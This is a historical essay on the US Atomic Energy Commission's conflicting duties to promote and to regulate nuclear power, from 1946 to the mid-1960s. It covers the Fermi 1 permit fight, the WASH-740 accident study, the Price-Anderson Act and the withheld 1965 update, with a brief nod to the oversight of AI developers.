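# The Atomic Energy Commission as promoter and regulator of nuclear power, and the reactor safety studies it withheld

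## One agency with two duties, 1946–1956

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a United States government agency, made the country's nuclear weapons from 1947 until its abolition in January 1975. In 1954 Congress gave it the additional duties of building up a private nuclear power industry and keeping that industry safe. In 1957 the AEC published a study of the worst damage a large reactor accident could do. Scientists drafted an update in 1964 and 1965, but the agency decided not to publish it. Congress later split the AEC into a regulator and a research agency. Governments now face a similar question about whether a body that develops or promotes artificial intelligence can also police it.

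### How a power reactor works and how it can fail

A nuclear plant, like a coal plant, makes electricity by turning water into steam that drives a turbine, but its heat comes from fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom, the nucleus can split, releasing heat and more neutrons. Those neutrons split more nuclei, which keeps the reaction going. One pound of uranium-235 yields about ten million kilowatt-hours of heat, according to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984). The uranium sits in ceramic pellets inside long metal tubes, and bundles of these tubes make up the reactor's core. Water flows through the core and carries the heat away. Operators control the reaction with rods that absorb neutrons, and they can stop it by pushing the rods all the way in.

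A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. The fragments of split atoms, known as fission products, are mostly radioactive, and their decay gives off heat that control rods cannot stop. At the moment of shutdown, this decay heat is about 7 percent of the reactor's previous output. A core that was producing 1,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 70 megawatts, and the fuel needs cooling until the decay heat has fallen much further.

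If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, engineers call it a loss-of-coolant accident. By the mid-1960s, this was the accident that worried them most. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) reports that, in the worst case, the core could overheat within seconds. Fuel that gets hot enough melts. A core melt frees fission products that the fuel pellets and tubes would otherwise have held, and may lead to their escape from the plant into air and water. High doses of radiation can cause sterility and cancer, and the highest doses can kill.

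Designers relied on two main defenses against accidents. Emergency core cooling systems spray or inject large volumes of water onto the fuel when the normal supply fails. The containment, a sealed steel and concrete structure around the reactor, often domed and as much as twenty stories high, is meant to hold whatever escapes from the core. In the early years, the AEC also preferred reactors to be far from towns as a further safeguard.

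Nobody could safely wait for large reactor accidents to learn how bad they would be. The physicist Edward Teller, who chaired the AEC's first reactor safety committee, explained that an error in the wrong place could endanger a whole city, so "the trials had to be on paper." Calculations were therefore the only measure of the danger available to engineers and the public. Whoever commissioned them and decided who could read them had considerable power over the debate about reactor safety.

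### A state monopoly

Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, nuclear technology belonged to the government. The AEC owned all fissionable material, meaning the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly all the plants that produced it. Five commissioners, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, headed the agency. The Act also created a legal category of secrets called "restricted data," which included information about weapons as well as "the use of fissionable material in the production of power." Anyone who disclosed such data with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

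Civilian reactor engineering began as a state secret, so outsiders without a security clearance could hardly criticize it. The first outsiders to get access were prospective builders. From January 1951, the AEC cleared engineers from companies such as Monsanto and Detroit Edison to study its reactor data and report on whether those companies could build their own power plants.

The AEC relied on contractors for most of its work. It had inherited the plants of the Manhattan Project, the wartime bomb program, along with the project's practice of hiring contractors to run them. According to Walker, the AEC employed about 6,700 people in 1952 and its contractors about 135,000; in 1969 the figures were about 7,200 and 125,000. Contractors also ran the national laboratories. The chemical company Union Carbide operated Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and a consortium of universities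 operated Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island. Much of the country's reactor expertise was in laboratories like these, which the AEC owned and funded.

### The 1954 Act and the case for a single agency

The United States had plenty of coal and oil in the early 1950s and no pressing need for nuclear electricity. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999* (Walker 2000) attributes the hurry to develop it mostly to the cold war. Officials feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would be first with civilian nuclear power, and one commissioner, Thomas Murray, spoke in 1953 of a "nuclear power race." President Eisenhower also wanted to show that the atom had peaceful uses. He asked Congress for a new law in February 1954 and signed it that August.

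The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies own and operate reactors under license, although the government kept title to the fuel. The act's statement of purpose set out both of the AEC's new duties in one sentence. The agency was to run a program "to encourage widespread participation in the development and utilization of atomic energy," and to do so "to the maximum extent consistent with" national security and "the health and safety of the public."

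Read strictly, that wording makes safety a limit on promotion, but the licensing sections tend to favor promotion. They required the AEC to impose only "the minimum amount" of regulation needed to meet its obligations, including safety, on reactors that had not yet proved their commercial worth. Every early power reactor fell into this category, and the AEC kept licensing plants under it through the 1960s, well after utilities had begun ordering them in quantity. Congress also did not define how safe a reactor had to be, and Mazuzan and Walker found little discussion of the question in the legislative record. The House and Senate reports on the bill treated it as evident that wider participation need not endanger the public, and left the standards to the AEC.

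Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the congressional committee that drafted the law, considered creating two agencies but decided against it for practical reasons. The country had few nuclear engineers, and two agencies would have competed for them. The technology was also so young that a separate regulator, cut off from research, might have worked at cross-purposes with the people still trying to make reactors work. The conflict of interest seemed a minor drawback by comparison. Many in the AEC feared instead that, as Commissioner Willard Libby put it in 1955, this "great benefit to mankind will be killed aborning by unnecessary regulation."

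The shortage of experts was a respectable argument against a separate regulator in 1954, but it should have weakened every year as universities and companies trained more of them. In 1970 the AEC's chairman and its head of regulation remarked to colleagues that the agency had been predicting one "in five or ten years" since 1955.

Meanwhile, the AEC was having trouble promoting nuclear power because utilities worried about the cost of plants and about accidents. In January 1955 it began offering utilities free research in its laboratories, money for their own research, and seven years' free use of government fuel. By that August, five companies or groups of companies had announced plants. The AEC was pleased, but the Joint Committee's Democrats were disappointed and in 1956 backed a bill to make the government build six reactors itself. The House narrowly voted it down. During these same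 months, the AEC was setting up its safety program under pressure to show that reactors were on the way.

### Who answered to whom

| Body | Work | Answered to |
|---|---|---|
| Five commissioners | Set policy and decided on reactor licenses, by majority vote | The president, who appointed them, and the Joint Committee |
| General manager | Ran the agency from day to day | The commissioners |
| Division of Reactor Development | Fostered civilian reactors and ran most reactor safety research | The general manager |
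| Regulatory staff | Wrote the safety rules and reviewed license applications | The general manager until 1961, then the commissioners |
| Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) | Gave a second opinion on the safety of each reactor | The commissioners, who appointed its members |
| National laboratories | Did research under contract | AEC field offices, and through them the general manager |

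The same five commissioners were responsible for both duties, and some of their staff were too. Harold Price, a government lawyer, organized the first regulatory staff in 1955 as the Division of Civilian Application, whose job was to license and encourage civilian uses of atomic energy. One of its branches worked out what regulations the AEC needed and also helped companies enter the business. The group that judged reactor hazards started with one engineer, one physicist and two secretaries, and a year later it had fourteen professionals.

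The regulatory staff stayed small. It numbered 339 in 1964 and 540 in 1971, when the AEC as a whole employed around 7,000, and most of the agency's money went to weapons and reactor development. Walker, who wrote his history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC's successor as regulator, says that other offices accepted that safety mattered but worried about overzealous regulators. It suited them to keep Price's staff "isolated, limited in size, and overburdened with work."

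The regulators also depended on the developers for facts. The Division of Reactor Development planned the safety experiments, and Price's staff could ask it for information but had no control over the program. The research was serious. In Idaho, scientists from Argonne National Laboratory subjected a small reactor, BORAX-I, to a power surge that melted part of its core, and confirmed that steam forming in the water slows the reaction. But when regulators wanted an answer to some other question, a division with a different job decided whether it was worth the money.

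The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) was the closest the AEC had to an independent reviewer of reactor safety. It grew out of a committee that the AEC set up under Teller in 1947 and merged with a second panel in 1953. Its members were part-time consultants, most of whom worked at universities, laboratories or other research institutions. Teller had a reactor's designers imagine the worst accident they could and show that their safety equipment would prevent it. The committee then tried to think of a worse one. If it succeeded, the designers' analysis was inadequate. Friends of Teller's who were impatient for progress called the group the "Committee for Reactor Prevention."

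Still, the ACRS could only advise, and the line between it and the staff was not always clear. Rogers McCullough, Teller's successor as chairman, was on leave from Monsanto when he became Price's deputy for hazards evaluation in the late summer of 1956. He held that post for about a year while still chairing the committee, and the double role made some members uneasy.

A company first obtained a construction permit and then, once the plant was built, an operating license. The AEC could grant the permit on "reasonable assurance" of safety while technical questions remained open, and its general manager told Congress in early 1956 that it would probably have to do so for all the demonstration power reactors. Some such rule was hard to avoid because most of these designs had never been built. But it meant that the AEC would face the hardest safety questions after a utility had paid for its plant,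 when refusing a license would be most costly.

### The Joint Committee

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy was the only body outside the agency with real authority over this work. It had eighteen members, nine from each house of Congress, and was the only joint committee that could draft legislation and recommend it for passage. Every bill on atomic energy went to it, and Congress usually passed what it proposed. By law the AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed" of all its activities. By the early 1960s the committee also authorized the AEC's entire budget. The AEC could not turn to a rival committee for support, as other agencies could.

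The committee was still a weak check on safety, because its members shared the AEC's goals and wanted to reach them sooner. Walker describes the relationship as a kind of symbiosis. The committee's complaints were often about licensing procedures and safety requirements that it thought were holding the industry back. Chet Holifield, a California congressman who sat on it from 1946 to 1974, pressed for both rapid growth and safety, but said less about which should give way when they conflicted. Skeptical members of Congress could not turn to another committee, because no other had jurisdiction.

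The committee did pay attention to safety. In 1954 the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, asked it to drop a requirement that the government test and license the people who run reactors, which he thought was a needless burden. Two members told him that an operator who pulled the wrong lever could endanger a whole community, and the requirement went into the law.

To press the AEC about a particular plant, the Joint Committee needed to know what the agency's own experts thought of it, but the AEC treated their opinions as internal papers and did not routinely send their recommendations even to the committee. In 1956 the AEC opened a public reading room for license applications, but left out the staff's safety analyses and the ACRS's reports. Meetings with applicants were closed. A citizen could petition for a hearing within thirty days after the AEC issued a permit, but had little information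 beforehand on which to base an objection.

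## A withheld committee report and the first accident study, 1956–1957

### The fast reactor at Lagoona Beach

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of companies led by Detroit Edison president Walker Cisler, applied to the AEC for a permit to build a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan. The site was on the shore of Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The company named the plant, now called Fermi 1, after the physicist Enrico Fermi.

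The design was the most ambitious in the AEC's demonstration program. Most power reactors use water to slow their neutrons, but a fast reactor leaves them at high speed. Some of the neutrons then turn uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction, into plutonium, which can. A breeder is a reactor that makes at least as much fuel as it uses. The coolant is liquid sodium instead of water. Sodium carries heat away very well, but it can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

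In November 1955, part of the core melted in EBR-I, a small breeder reactor the AEC had run in Idaho since 1951. Scientists there were studying a worrying tendency of the chain reaction to speed up, under some conditions, as the core got hotter. They knew the experiment might melt fuel and had planned a quick shutdown. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the operator misunderstood a signal and started to lower the control rods by a slow method. The chief scientist noticed and used the fast method, but two seconds had passed and it was too late to save the core.

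The ACRS, the AEC's panel of outside safety experts, reviewed Cisler's application, and its chairman, Rogers McCullough, sent its findings to the AEC's general manager in a letter dated June 6, 1956. The committee found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the plant could run at Lagoona Beach without danger to the public, though it knew of no facts or calculations showing that the reactor would be unsafe there. Nobody had established why EBR-I became unstable, so the committee could not rule out the same fault in a far larger reactor. It also could not rule out that melting fuel would fall together, restart the chain reaction and burst the containment. The committee wanted experiments on both questions but doubted that the AEC could finish them before the company's planned start-up in 1959 or 1960.

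Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who led the committee's work on fast reactors, was one of its optimists and expected the experiments to settle both questions. He was less confident about problems nobody had thought of. He wrote to the committee's secretary that new technologies always produced surprises, many of them "matters of apparently trivial detail" that could still affect safety. The way to find them was to build a prototype first, and some members wanted one at a remote site whatever the experiments showed. Brooks thought the committee should take the most cautious view and let the commissioners decide how much risk the project was worth. That was a sensible division of labor, but the commissioners had already accepted the reactor into a program they badly wanted to succeed.

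### How the AEC handled the letter

On June 28, members of a House appropriations subcommittee complained to the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, that private companies were making little progress. Strauss replied that Cisler's group would break ground on August 8 and that he intended to be there, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day Commissioner Thomas Murray read the ACRS's conclusions aloud to the same subcommittee to support a request for more research money. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson, chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, about the letter.

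Anderson demanded a copy of the letter. The AEC had a duty to keep his committee informed, which Walker calls "a potent instrument for airing criticism." The commissioners sent the letter on July 13 but asked the Joint Committee to keep it "administratively confidential," and the committee returned it. The commissioners refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. Strauss and his colleagues argued that advisers would be less frank if they expected publication, and Harold Price, the head of the regulatory staff, thought outsiders would misread a letter that was one step in a longer discussion.

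These were respectable reasons, but the AEC had not applied them to the company. Price had given it a copy of the letter in mid-June, so Cisler's engineers could read the criticism and prepare an answer while the governor of the state where they wanted to build could not. When the commissioners learned this in October, they released the letter and told the Joint Committee that their request for confidentiality had been "a mistake."

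By then the commissioners had granted the permit. In July the company had promised to do many of the tests the ACRS wanted. Price's staff agreed with the committee that nobody could yet give assurance of safe operation, but expected the problems to be solved before the plant needed an operating license. On August 1 the commissioners voted three to one in favor, with Murray against. Harold Vance, who voted yes, acknowledged that they would ordinarily want to be satisfied about safety first, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program." Murray asked the others to mention the split vote in the press release, but they declined.

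McCullough told his committee a week later that, in his view, the AEC had not gone against their advice, because it had tied the project to its research on fast reactors. He called the result "temporarily a happy solution."

### The unions' challenge

Anderson accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings, a reference to the secret English court of the seventeenth century. He and Representative Chet Holifield both called for separating regulation from promotion. On August 31, three unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the AEC to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. Their motives were mixed. Organized labor preferred publicly owned power plants, a presidential election was approaching, and Anderson had urged Walter Reuther, the leader of the auto workers, to intervene. But the unions supported nuclear power, and Reuther said they would back this reactor if experts could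 publicly show that it was safe.

The AEC agreed to a hearing but let construction continue. In December 1956 Price warned the agency's consultants that appearing voluntarily might violate conflict-of-interest laws and expose them to prosecution. The general manager narrowed the warning in late January, after the hearing had started. No atomic expert testified voluntarily for the unions, probably because the AEC employed or paid so much of the field. The AEC did declassify all or part of 58 of the 73 documents the unions requested, and four ACRS members said under cross-examination that they stood by the letter.

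Midway through the hearing, the AEC announced a contract giving the company up to $4.45 million worth of research and other help. The terms were standard, and negotiations had begun long before the dispute. Even so, the agency was now subsidizing a project while ruling on its permit. Benjamin Sigal, the unions' lawyer, called the combination of duties "an invitation to schizophrenia."

The commissioners upheld the permit in December 1958. In June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that it was illegal, because the AEC had to be as sure of a reactor's safety before construction as before operation. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling seven to two in June 1961, without considering whether the reactor was safe. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that Congress had intended a step-by-step process, so the AEC could put off its definitive finding on safety until the company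 applied to run the plant.

In dissent, Justice William Douglas argued that once a company had spent millions on a plant, the momentum would favor the company over the public. The AEC answered that Cisler's group had accepted the financial risk "with its eyes wide open" and had no promise of a license. This addressed the company's legal rights but did little to relieve the pressure on regulators that worried Douglas.

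In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium through part of Fermi 1's core, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt. The cause was closer to the trivial surprises Brooks had warned about than to the instability that had most worried his committee.

### Who would pay for an accident

Companies also feared a large accident. Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, told the Joint Committee in 1954 that the damage could exceed everything a contractor or its insurer owned. Insurance companies responded by forming pools that by 1956 could offer about $60 million of cover for each plant. No other American industry had ever been able to get more than $15 million. Utilities still wanted protection against losses above $60 million.

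In May 1956 the AEC proposed that the government cover all such losses without limit, since nobody could say how large they might be. Anderson, who had once owned an insurance agency, thought Congress would never accept unlimited liability. He preferred a ceiling of $500 million, which his staff director, James Ramey, had suggested because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars.

Commissioner Willard Libby then weakened the AEC's case by giving the Joint Committee a damage estimate. He testified that if a reactor producing 100 megawatts of heat released all its fission products, property damage would be between $50 million and $200 million. Anderson asked why, in that case, the government could not set a limit. A month later the AEC sent new estimates based on electrical output, which is roughly a quarter of a reactor's heat output. For a plant producing 200 megawatts of electricity,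 the size a Chicago utility was planning, the damage could reach $900 million, but Anderson kept his ceiling at $500 million.

Democrats kept the bill from a vote that summer after losing the fight over government-built reactors. Anderson used the delay to ask the AEC for a thorough study of the damage a runaway reactor could cause, with its assumptions explained. Price and his deputy, Frank Pittman, drew up a plan and warned that on many points they could offer little more than "intelligent guesses." They gave the work to Brookhaven National Laboratory, where the engineer and physicist Kenneth Downes led it. The commissioners received the study on March 15, 1957, ten days before Congress was due to hold hearings on a new version of the bill.

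### How WASH-740 worked

The report was titled *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants* (1957), but most people came to call it by its document number, WASH-740. Downes and his colleagues started with an imaginary plant. According to the AEC's abstract, it produced 500 megawatts of heat, which would yield between 100 and 200 megawatts of electricity. The plant stood beside a large body of water about thirty miles from a major city, much like the Lagoona Beach site. Its reactor had been running for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly its full stock of fission products.

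WASH-740 put the edge of the plant's land 2,000 feet from the reactor. In 1948, when government reactors had no containment, the AEC's safety committee calculated the radius of the area to keep clear, in miles, as 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. For a reactor producing 500 megawatts (500,000 kilowatts) of heat, that radius is about seven miles. WASH-740's boundary was much closer because designers now expected a containment building to provide most of the protection that distance had provided before.

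The team then assumed three accidents of increasing severity. It did not work out the chain of failures that would lead to each one. Mazuzan and Walker give these results:

| Assumed accident | Fission products that escape the containment | Deaths | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core fails, containment holds | None | None likely in the best conditions | None likely in the best conditions |
| Partial release | All the xenon, krypton, bromine and iodine, and 1 percent of the strontium | 2 to 900 | 10 to 13,000 |
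| Large release | 50 percent of everything | 0 to 3,400 | 0 to 43,000 |

The 1948 rule was also based on the assumption that half the fission products would escape. Iodine and strontium received special attention because they are the most dangerous to the body.

For each of the two accidents that released radioactivity into the air, the team worked out where the cloud would go under eight sets of conditions, combining dry or rainy weather, day or night, and two mixtures of particle sizes. Rain washes radioactive material out of the air near the plant, which increases contamination nearby and reduces it farther away. The team then estimated how much exposure would kill or injure people, and how much contamination would make land, crops, buildings or water unusable or expensive to clean.

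Libby had testified the year before about a smaller accident, in which a reactor producing 10 megawatts of heat released 1 percent of its fission products. He said crops would probably be unfit for use over one to five square miles, and 50 to 100 acres might be unusable for about two years unless someone thoroughly decontaminated them. WASH-740's large release was 50 percent of the fission products from a reactor fifty times as powerful, or roughly 2,500 times as much radioactivity, although the affected area would not necessarily grow in proportion.

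In the large release, property damage ranged from $500,000 to about $7 billion. With the same failure inside the plant, deaths could range from zero to 3,400, depending on the weather and the size of the particles. The highest figures for deaths, injuries and damage come from separate ranges, so they do not necessarily describe a single accident, though people have usually quoted them as if they did.

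The Brookhaven team acknowledged that its estimates were rough, and it chose pessimistic values where it was very unsure. But it warned that an extremely unlucky combination of conditions could do more damage than its worst case, and it declined to name an upper limit. This supported the AEC's original argument for unlimited cover.

### The odds

Anyone deciding whether to build reactors also needed to know how likely such an accident was, and the team had much less evidence about this. It considered relying on experience, but too few reactors had operated since 1942 for their good record to yield useful statistics. It also considered estimating the chance that each part of a plant would fail and combining the results, as a federal study would attempt in the 1970s, but in 1957 nobody had dependable numbers for the individual parts.

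So the team asked experts for their judgment. Some refused, because they thought such a calculation impossible or feared that a number would make them look more certain than they were. The few who answered put the chance of a major release outside the containment between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per year of a reactor's operation, a ten-thousandfold range. The report stated that the estimates had "no demonstrable basis in fact."

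Even so, WASH-740 used these estimates to compare reactors with cars. It took the most pessimistic one, a one in 100,000 chance of a major accident per reactor per year, and assumed that the country had a hundred reactors and that each accident killed 3,000 people. That implies one accident every thousand years, or an average of three deaths a year. Each American at the time would have had about one chance in 50 million of dying in a reactor accident in any year, against one in 5,000 of dying in a car accident. The arithmetic was correct, but the comparison depended on an expert's hunch. The yearly average also obscured the possibility that thousands of people might die at once, which was what made reactors frightening.

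Insurers, who had to price the same uncertainty, provisionally quoted $250,000 a year in February 1957 for liability cover on the Chicago utility's plant. If that bought the full $60 million, it would have been a fair price for a total loss about once in 240 years. The insurers need not have expected accidents that often, because they also had to cover smaller claims, had almost no data, and promised to return much of the money after ten years if losses stayed low. But they were plainly unwilling to base the premium on the experts' numbers.

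### The Price-Anderson Act

The AEC now had to show that an accident could ruin any company and its insurers, so that the government would agree to insure the industry. It also had to show that such an accident would almost certainly never happen, so that the public would keep supporting reactors near cities. These arguments were in tension, though both could be true. When Anderson had wondered in 1956 why such a careful industry needed the bill at all, Senator Henry Jackson had reminded him that a small chance of an accident did not mean a small amount of damage. But the reassuring odds were based on a handful of guesses, while the damage figures had at least been calculated, however roughly.

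The AEC tried to manage the difficulty by emphasizing that the accidents were unlikely. The report's subtitle described them as "theoretically possible but highly improbable." Before the hearings, Libby suggested that the agency stress how hypothetical the cases were, and Strauss agreed. Strauss then told the Joint Committee that experts believed the probability of a major accident was "exceedingly low," and argued that the study showed why Congress should pass the bill.

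McCune said more bluntly that without the law, General Electric would stop work on the Chicago utility's plant, and he expected other companies to do the same. Holifield, by contrast, cited the worst case in WASH-740 as a reason to vote against what he considered a large subsidy, and he wanted companies to build their reactors at isolated sites. Few of his colleagues seemed interested. Mazuzan and Walker report that the House struggled to keep enough members in the chamber to do business, and it passed the bill on a voice vote.

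President Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act on September 2, 1957. It required the owner of a large power reactor to carry as much private insurance as was available, then about $60 million. The government would pay for damage above that, up to another $500 million. The total of $560 million was the limit on liability for everyone involved, including the companies that designed the plant and supplied its parts. If claims exceeded that limit, victims would have to share the money unless Congress added to it.

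The $560 million fund could have covered at most 8 percent of the $7 billion in property damage in WASH-740's worst case. Property owners would have received even less, because the fund also had to compensate the injured and the families of the dead. Congress had the study when it voted, and kept the ceiling that Ramey had proposed before the study existed. For less severe accidents the act was an improvement, since a bankrupt utility could have paid its victims very little.

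Anderson attached to the bill the reforms he had wanted since the Lagoona Beach dispute. They made the ACRS permanent by law, required it to review every power reactor, and obliged the AEC to publish the committee's reports and hold a public hearing on each application. The AEC disliked these provisions but accepted them to get the insurance. Holifield also proposed barring the AEC from issuing a license if the ACRS report was unfavorable, but the House overwhelmingly rejected this.

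Congress did not split the agency. Price and the AEC's general counsel had repeated the practical objections raised in 1954. David Toll, who studied the question for the Joint Committee, found the arguments against a split convincing for the time being, but considered them "perhaps more persuasive than they will be at a later stage."

The new publication rule applied to the ACRS's reports on particular plants but not to general accident studies like WASH-740, which the AEC hoped to update from time to time. The government cover was available only to plants licensed in the next ten years, so Congress would have to return to the subject when reactors were much larger.

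## The 1965 update and the decision not to publish it

### A promise to Holifield

The Price-Anderson Act offered government accident cover only to plants that the AEC licensed by August 1, 1967. In 1963 Jersey Central Power and Light, a utility preparing to order a reactor for Oyster Creek, New Jersey, asked the agency whether this meant a construction permit or an operating license. The utility expected to have only the permit by the deadline, and it understood from reactor manufacturers that no owner could do without the cover. The AEC's general counsel thought a construction permit was enough, but the agency asked Congress for a short amendment to remove any doubt.

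The coal industry opposed the request. Coal producers, railroads, the miners' union and others had formed the National Coal Policy Conference in 1959, and in 1963 it began a campaign against federal support for nuclear power. In March 1964 John Saylor, a congressman from the coalfields of western Pennsylvania, introduced a bill to deny the cover to any plant that lacked an operating license by the deadline. He argued that taxpayers should not have to insure reactors if they were as safe as the industry and the AEC insisted.

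At a hearing on the AEC's amendment, Chet Holifield, who had opposed the original act, asked James Ramey whether the cover was still necessary. Ramey, now an AEC commissioner, had proposed the act's $500 million ceiling when he was the Joint Committee's staff director. Holifield also asked, quite casually by Walker's account, for a commitment before the AEC sought an extension of the act: "You will make an effort, then, to update the Brookhaven Study." Ramey answered, "Yes, sir," which committed the AEC to a new version of WASH-740. Congress soon passed the amendment.

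### The rules of the study

The regulatory staff took charge of the update. Clifford Beck, a physicist who was Harold Price's deputy and the staff's senior technical expert, had chaired the steering committee for the 1957 study. He now formed another, with about ten members from various parts of the AEC. In July 1964 Brookhaven National Laboratory agreed to do the calculations and hoped to finish within three months. Kenneth Downes again led the work, with a team of ten scientists.

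When the steering committee first met, on August 5, its members agreed that the report should have "a maximum degree of objectivity." They also discussed how the public would react, since too pessimistic a report would make nuclear power harder to accept and one that wasn't pessimistic enough would look like a whitewash. Some members expected better news than in 1957, because engineers had since learned a good deal about reactors and improved containment and emergency equipment. But reactors were also getting bigger, and a more powerful reactor builds up more fission products in its core. WASH-740's imaginary plant would have produced between 100 and 200 megawatts of electricity, while Oyster Creek was to produce 515 and the Connecticut Yankee plant 550.

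Downes's team declined to estimate how likely an accident was, because it had little reliable data and no special expertise in the subject. It also did not count on emergency cooling or other safety equipment. These two choices largely determined what it would find. Its assignment was to calculate the worst imaginable accident, which Downes defined as the most pessimistic one "that cannot be shown false." He warned the committee that for large plants this definition would lead to "very horrible results."

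AEC officials complained that a study was pointless if it gave no probabilities and assumed that no safety equipment worked. They pointed to recent experiments and design improvements that should improve the results. Downes replied that these were unproven, too small to matter, or liable to fail. The containment would hold the radioactivity if it worked, but nobody had shown that it was certain to work.

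His rule put the whole burden of proof on the optimists. That made sense for an insurance law, because Congress needed to know how large a claim might be, but it was less suited to telling people what to expect from a nearby plant. Officials who thought the results would frighten the public unfairly had a point, but they should have explained the rule, as WASH-740 had at least tried to do.

David Okrent, who represented the ACRS on the steering committee, complained that some of his colleagues seemed "unhappy with the catastrophic results" and seemed to hope another group would come up with optimistic odds. Beck agreed with him that the committee could not ignore results just because they were unpleasant.

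### The objections of the reactor developers

The strongest resistance came from the Division of Reactor Development, which promoted civilian reactors. On November 13, 1964, Stanley Szawlewicz, who ran its research and development branch, wrote to a colleague about the likely effect of publishing the update based on Brookhaven's assumptions. He predicted that opponents of reactor sites, "including the coal lobby," would ignore the AEC's statements that the worst accidents were incredible, however often it repeated them. He suggested that Brookhaven instead study "reasonable accidents that are still considered incredible by most standards."

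William Cottrell, who coordinated nuclear safety research at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, wrote to Downes a few days later. He objected that experiments at Oak Ridge suggested damaged fuel would release less radioactivity than Brookhaven assumed. He also warned that the study would be misunderstood by the public and would hold back a beneficial technology. Later that month, safety experts from Oak Ridge and the AEC's reactor testing station in Idaho met with people from Szawlewicz's division. They agreed informally to look for data that would soften the estimates and to try to persuade the steering committee to move the assumptions in a more "reasonable direction."

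Cottrell's complaint was scientifically legitimate, and Downes considered it. He told the steering committee in December that he knew of no data, including the recent experiments, that would reduce the estimated consequences much. Szawlewicz's idea got no serious hearing. It would have departed from the 1957 method, and a calculation that assumed less than the worst case could not have established an upper limit.

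Any assumptions the study made about safety systems would also cause a problem for the AEC. If it assumed that emergency cooling and containment would work, little or no radioactivity would leave the plant, and Congress would have no reason to extend the Price-Anderson Act. If it assumed that they would fail, the results would justify the act but alarm the public. The AEC had faced the same problem in 1957, but by 1964 it had also been through public fights over proposed reactors at Ravenswood in New York City and at Bodega Bay and Malibu in California.

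### The accident and the numbers

Downes described his hypothetical accident to the steering committee on December 16, 1964. He assumed a plant producing 1,000 megawatts of electricity, about twice the size of Oyster Creek. The core melts and drops to the bottom of the pressure vessel, the thick steel tank that holds it. The temperature there passes 800 degrees Celsius within three hours. All the safety equipment fails, and a large hole opens in the containment. Radioactivity could then spread over an area the size of Pennsylvania.

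The update never became a finished report, so its best-known numbers come from different stages of the work:

| Estimate | Status |
|---|---|
| Up to 45,000 deaths | An early estimate. Brookhaven soon decided to leave deaths and injuries out because the figures were so doubtful and would provoke an emotional reaction |
| Consequences 40 to 100 times worse than in 1957 | What the Brookhaven scientists indicated at the meeting on December 16, 1964 |
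| 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometers significantly contaminated | Calculated by January 1965 for a separate technical document that Brookhaven planned to publish later |
| $17 billion in damage | Intended for the same document |

WASH-740's worst case had 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The new figure for deaths is about thirteen times as high, and the one for damage is less than two and a half times as high. Both increases are far below the scientists' range of 40 to 100, and Walker does not specify which consequence they meant.

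Part of the explanation is that different kinds of harm grow at different rates. The new reactor had five to ten times the electrical output of the old one, and so roughly five to ten times the fission products. WASH-740's worst case assumed that half of the old reactor's fission products escaped, so even if all of the new reactor's escaped, the release would be at most about twenty times as large.

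The area of contaminated land can grow faster than the size of the release. If contamination falls with distance raised to the power of 1.5, and the cloud widens in proportion to the distance it travels, then a release 20 times as large would spread a given level of contamination about seven times as far and over about 54 times as much land. The exact relationship depends on the weather, but an area 40 to 100 times as large is plausible.

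Radiation kills quickly only at high doses, so the number of deaths depends on how many people live fairly close to the plant. The cost of property damage depends on what the cloud passes over and how much contamination the authorities will tolerate. Once a cloud has crossed a city, the next thousand square kilometers may be mostly farmland, which adds a lot to the contaminated area but much less to the cost.

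At the same meeting, Beck proposed that Brookhaven deal with the numbers by writing two reports. The first, of fifteen to twenty pages, would explain in words that a major accident could be worse than in WASH-740, without giving a figure for how much worse. The second would appear several months later with the data and calculations, but would not connect them to the question of liability. Beck denied that he wanted to hide anything, since both reports would be public. He thought the first would be enough for Congress, which would probably extend the act if it learned that there was no reason to lower the 1957 estimates. Some of those present seemed uneasy, but they agreed to try it.

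The plan was more open than what the AEC eventually did, but it would still have separated the numbers from the one decision Holifield had requested them for.

### A ceiling of one in 500

Because Brookhaven would not estimate probabilities, Beck turned to the Planning Research Corporation, a company already working on such methods for the AEC. Its analysts used the record of American reactors of various types, which together had run for about 1,500 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). They concluded with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a catastrophe was no higher than one in 500 per reactor-year.

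A short calculation gives the same figure. If the true chance of a catastrophe is *p* per reactor-year, the chance of going 1,500 reactor-years without one is (1 − *p*)^1500, which is very nearly e^(−1500*p*). Statisticians set this chance to 5 percent to find the highest value of *p* that is still plausible given the record. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, 1500*p* must be about 3, so *p* is about 3/1500, or one in 500.

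The result is only an upper limit on the risk. If the true risk had been one in 500 per reactor-year, the chance of a clean record over 1,500 reactor-years would have been 5 percent. That chance would have been 74 percent at one in 5,000, 97 percent at one in 50,000, and almost 100 percent at one in a billion. The record was therefore decent evidence against a risk much above one in 500, but it was of little use in distinguishing one in 50,000 from one in a billion. The analysts believed the true risk was below their limit but did not have enough data to prove it.

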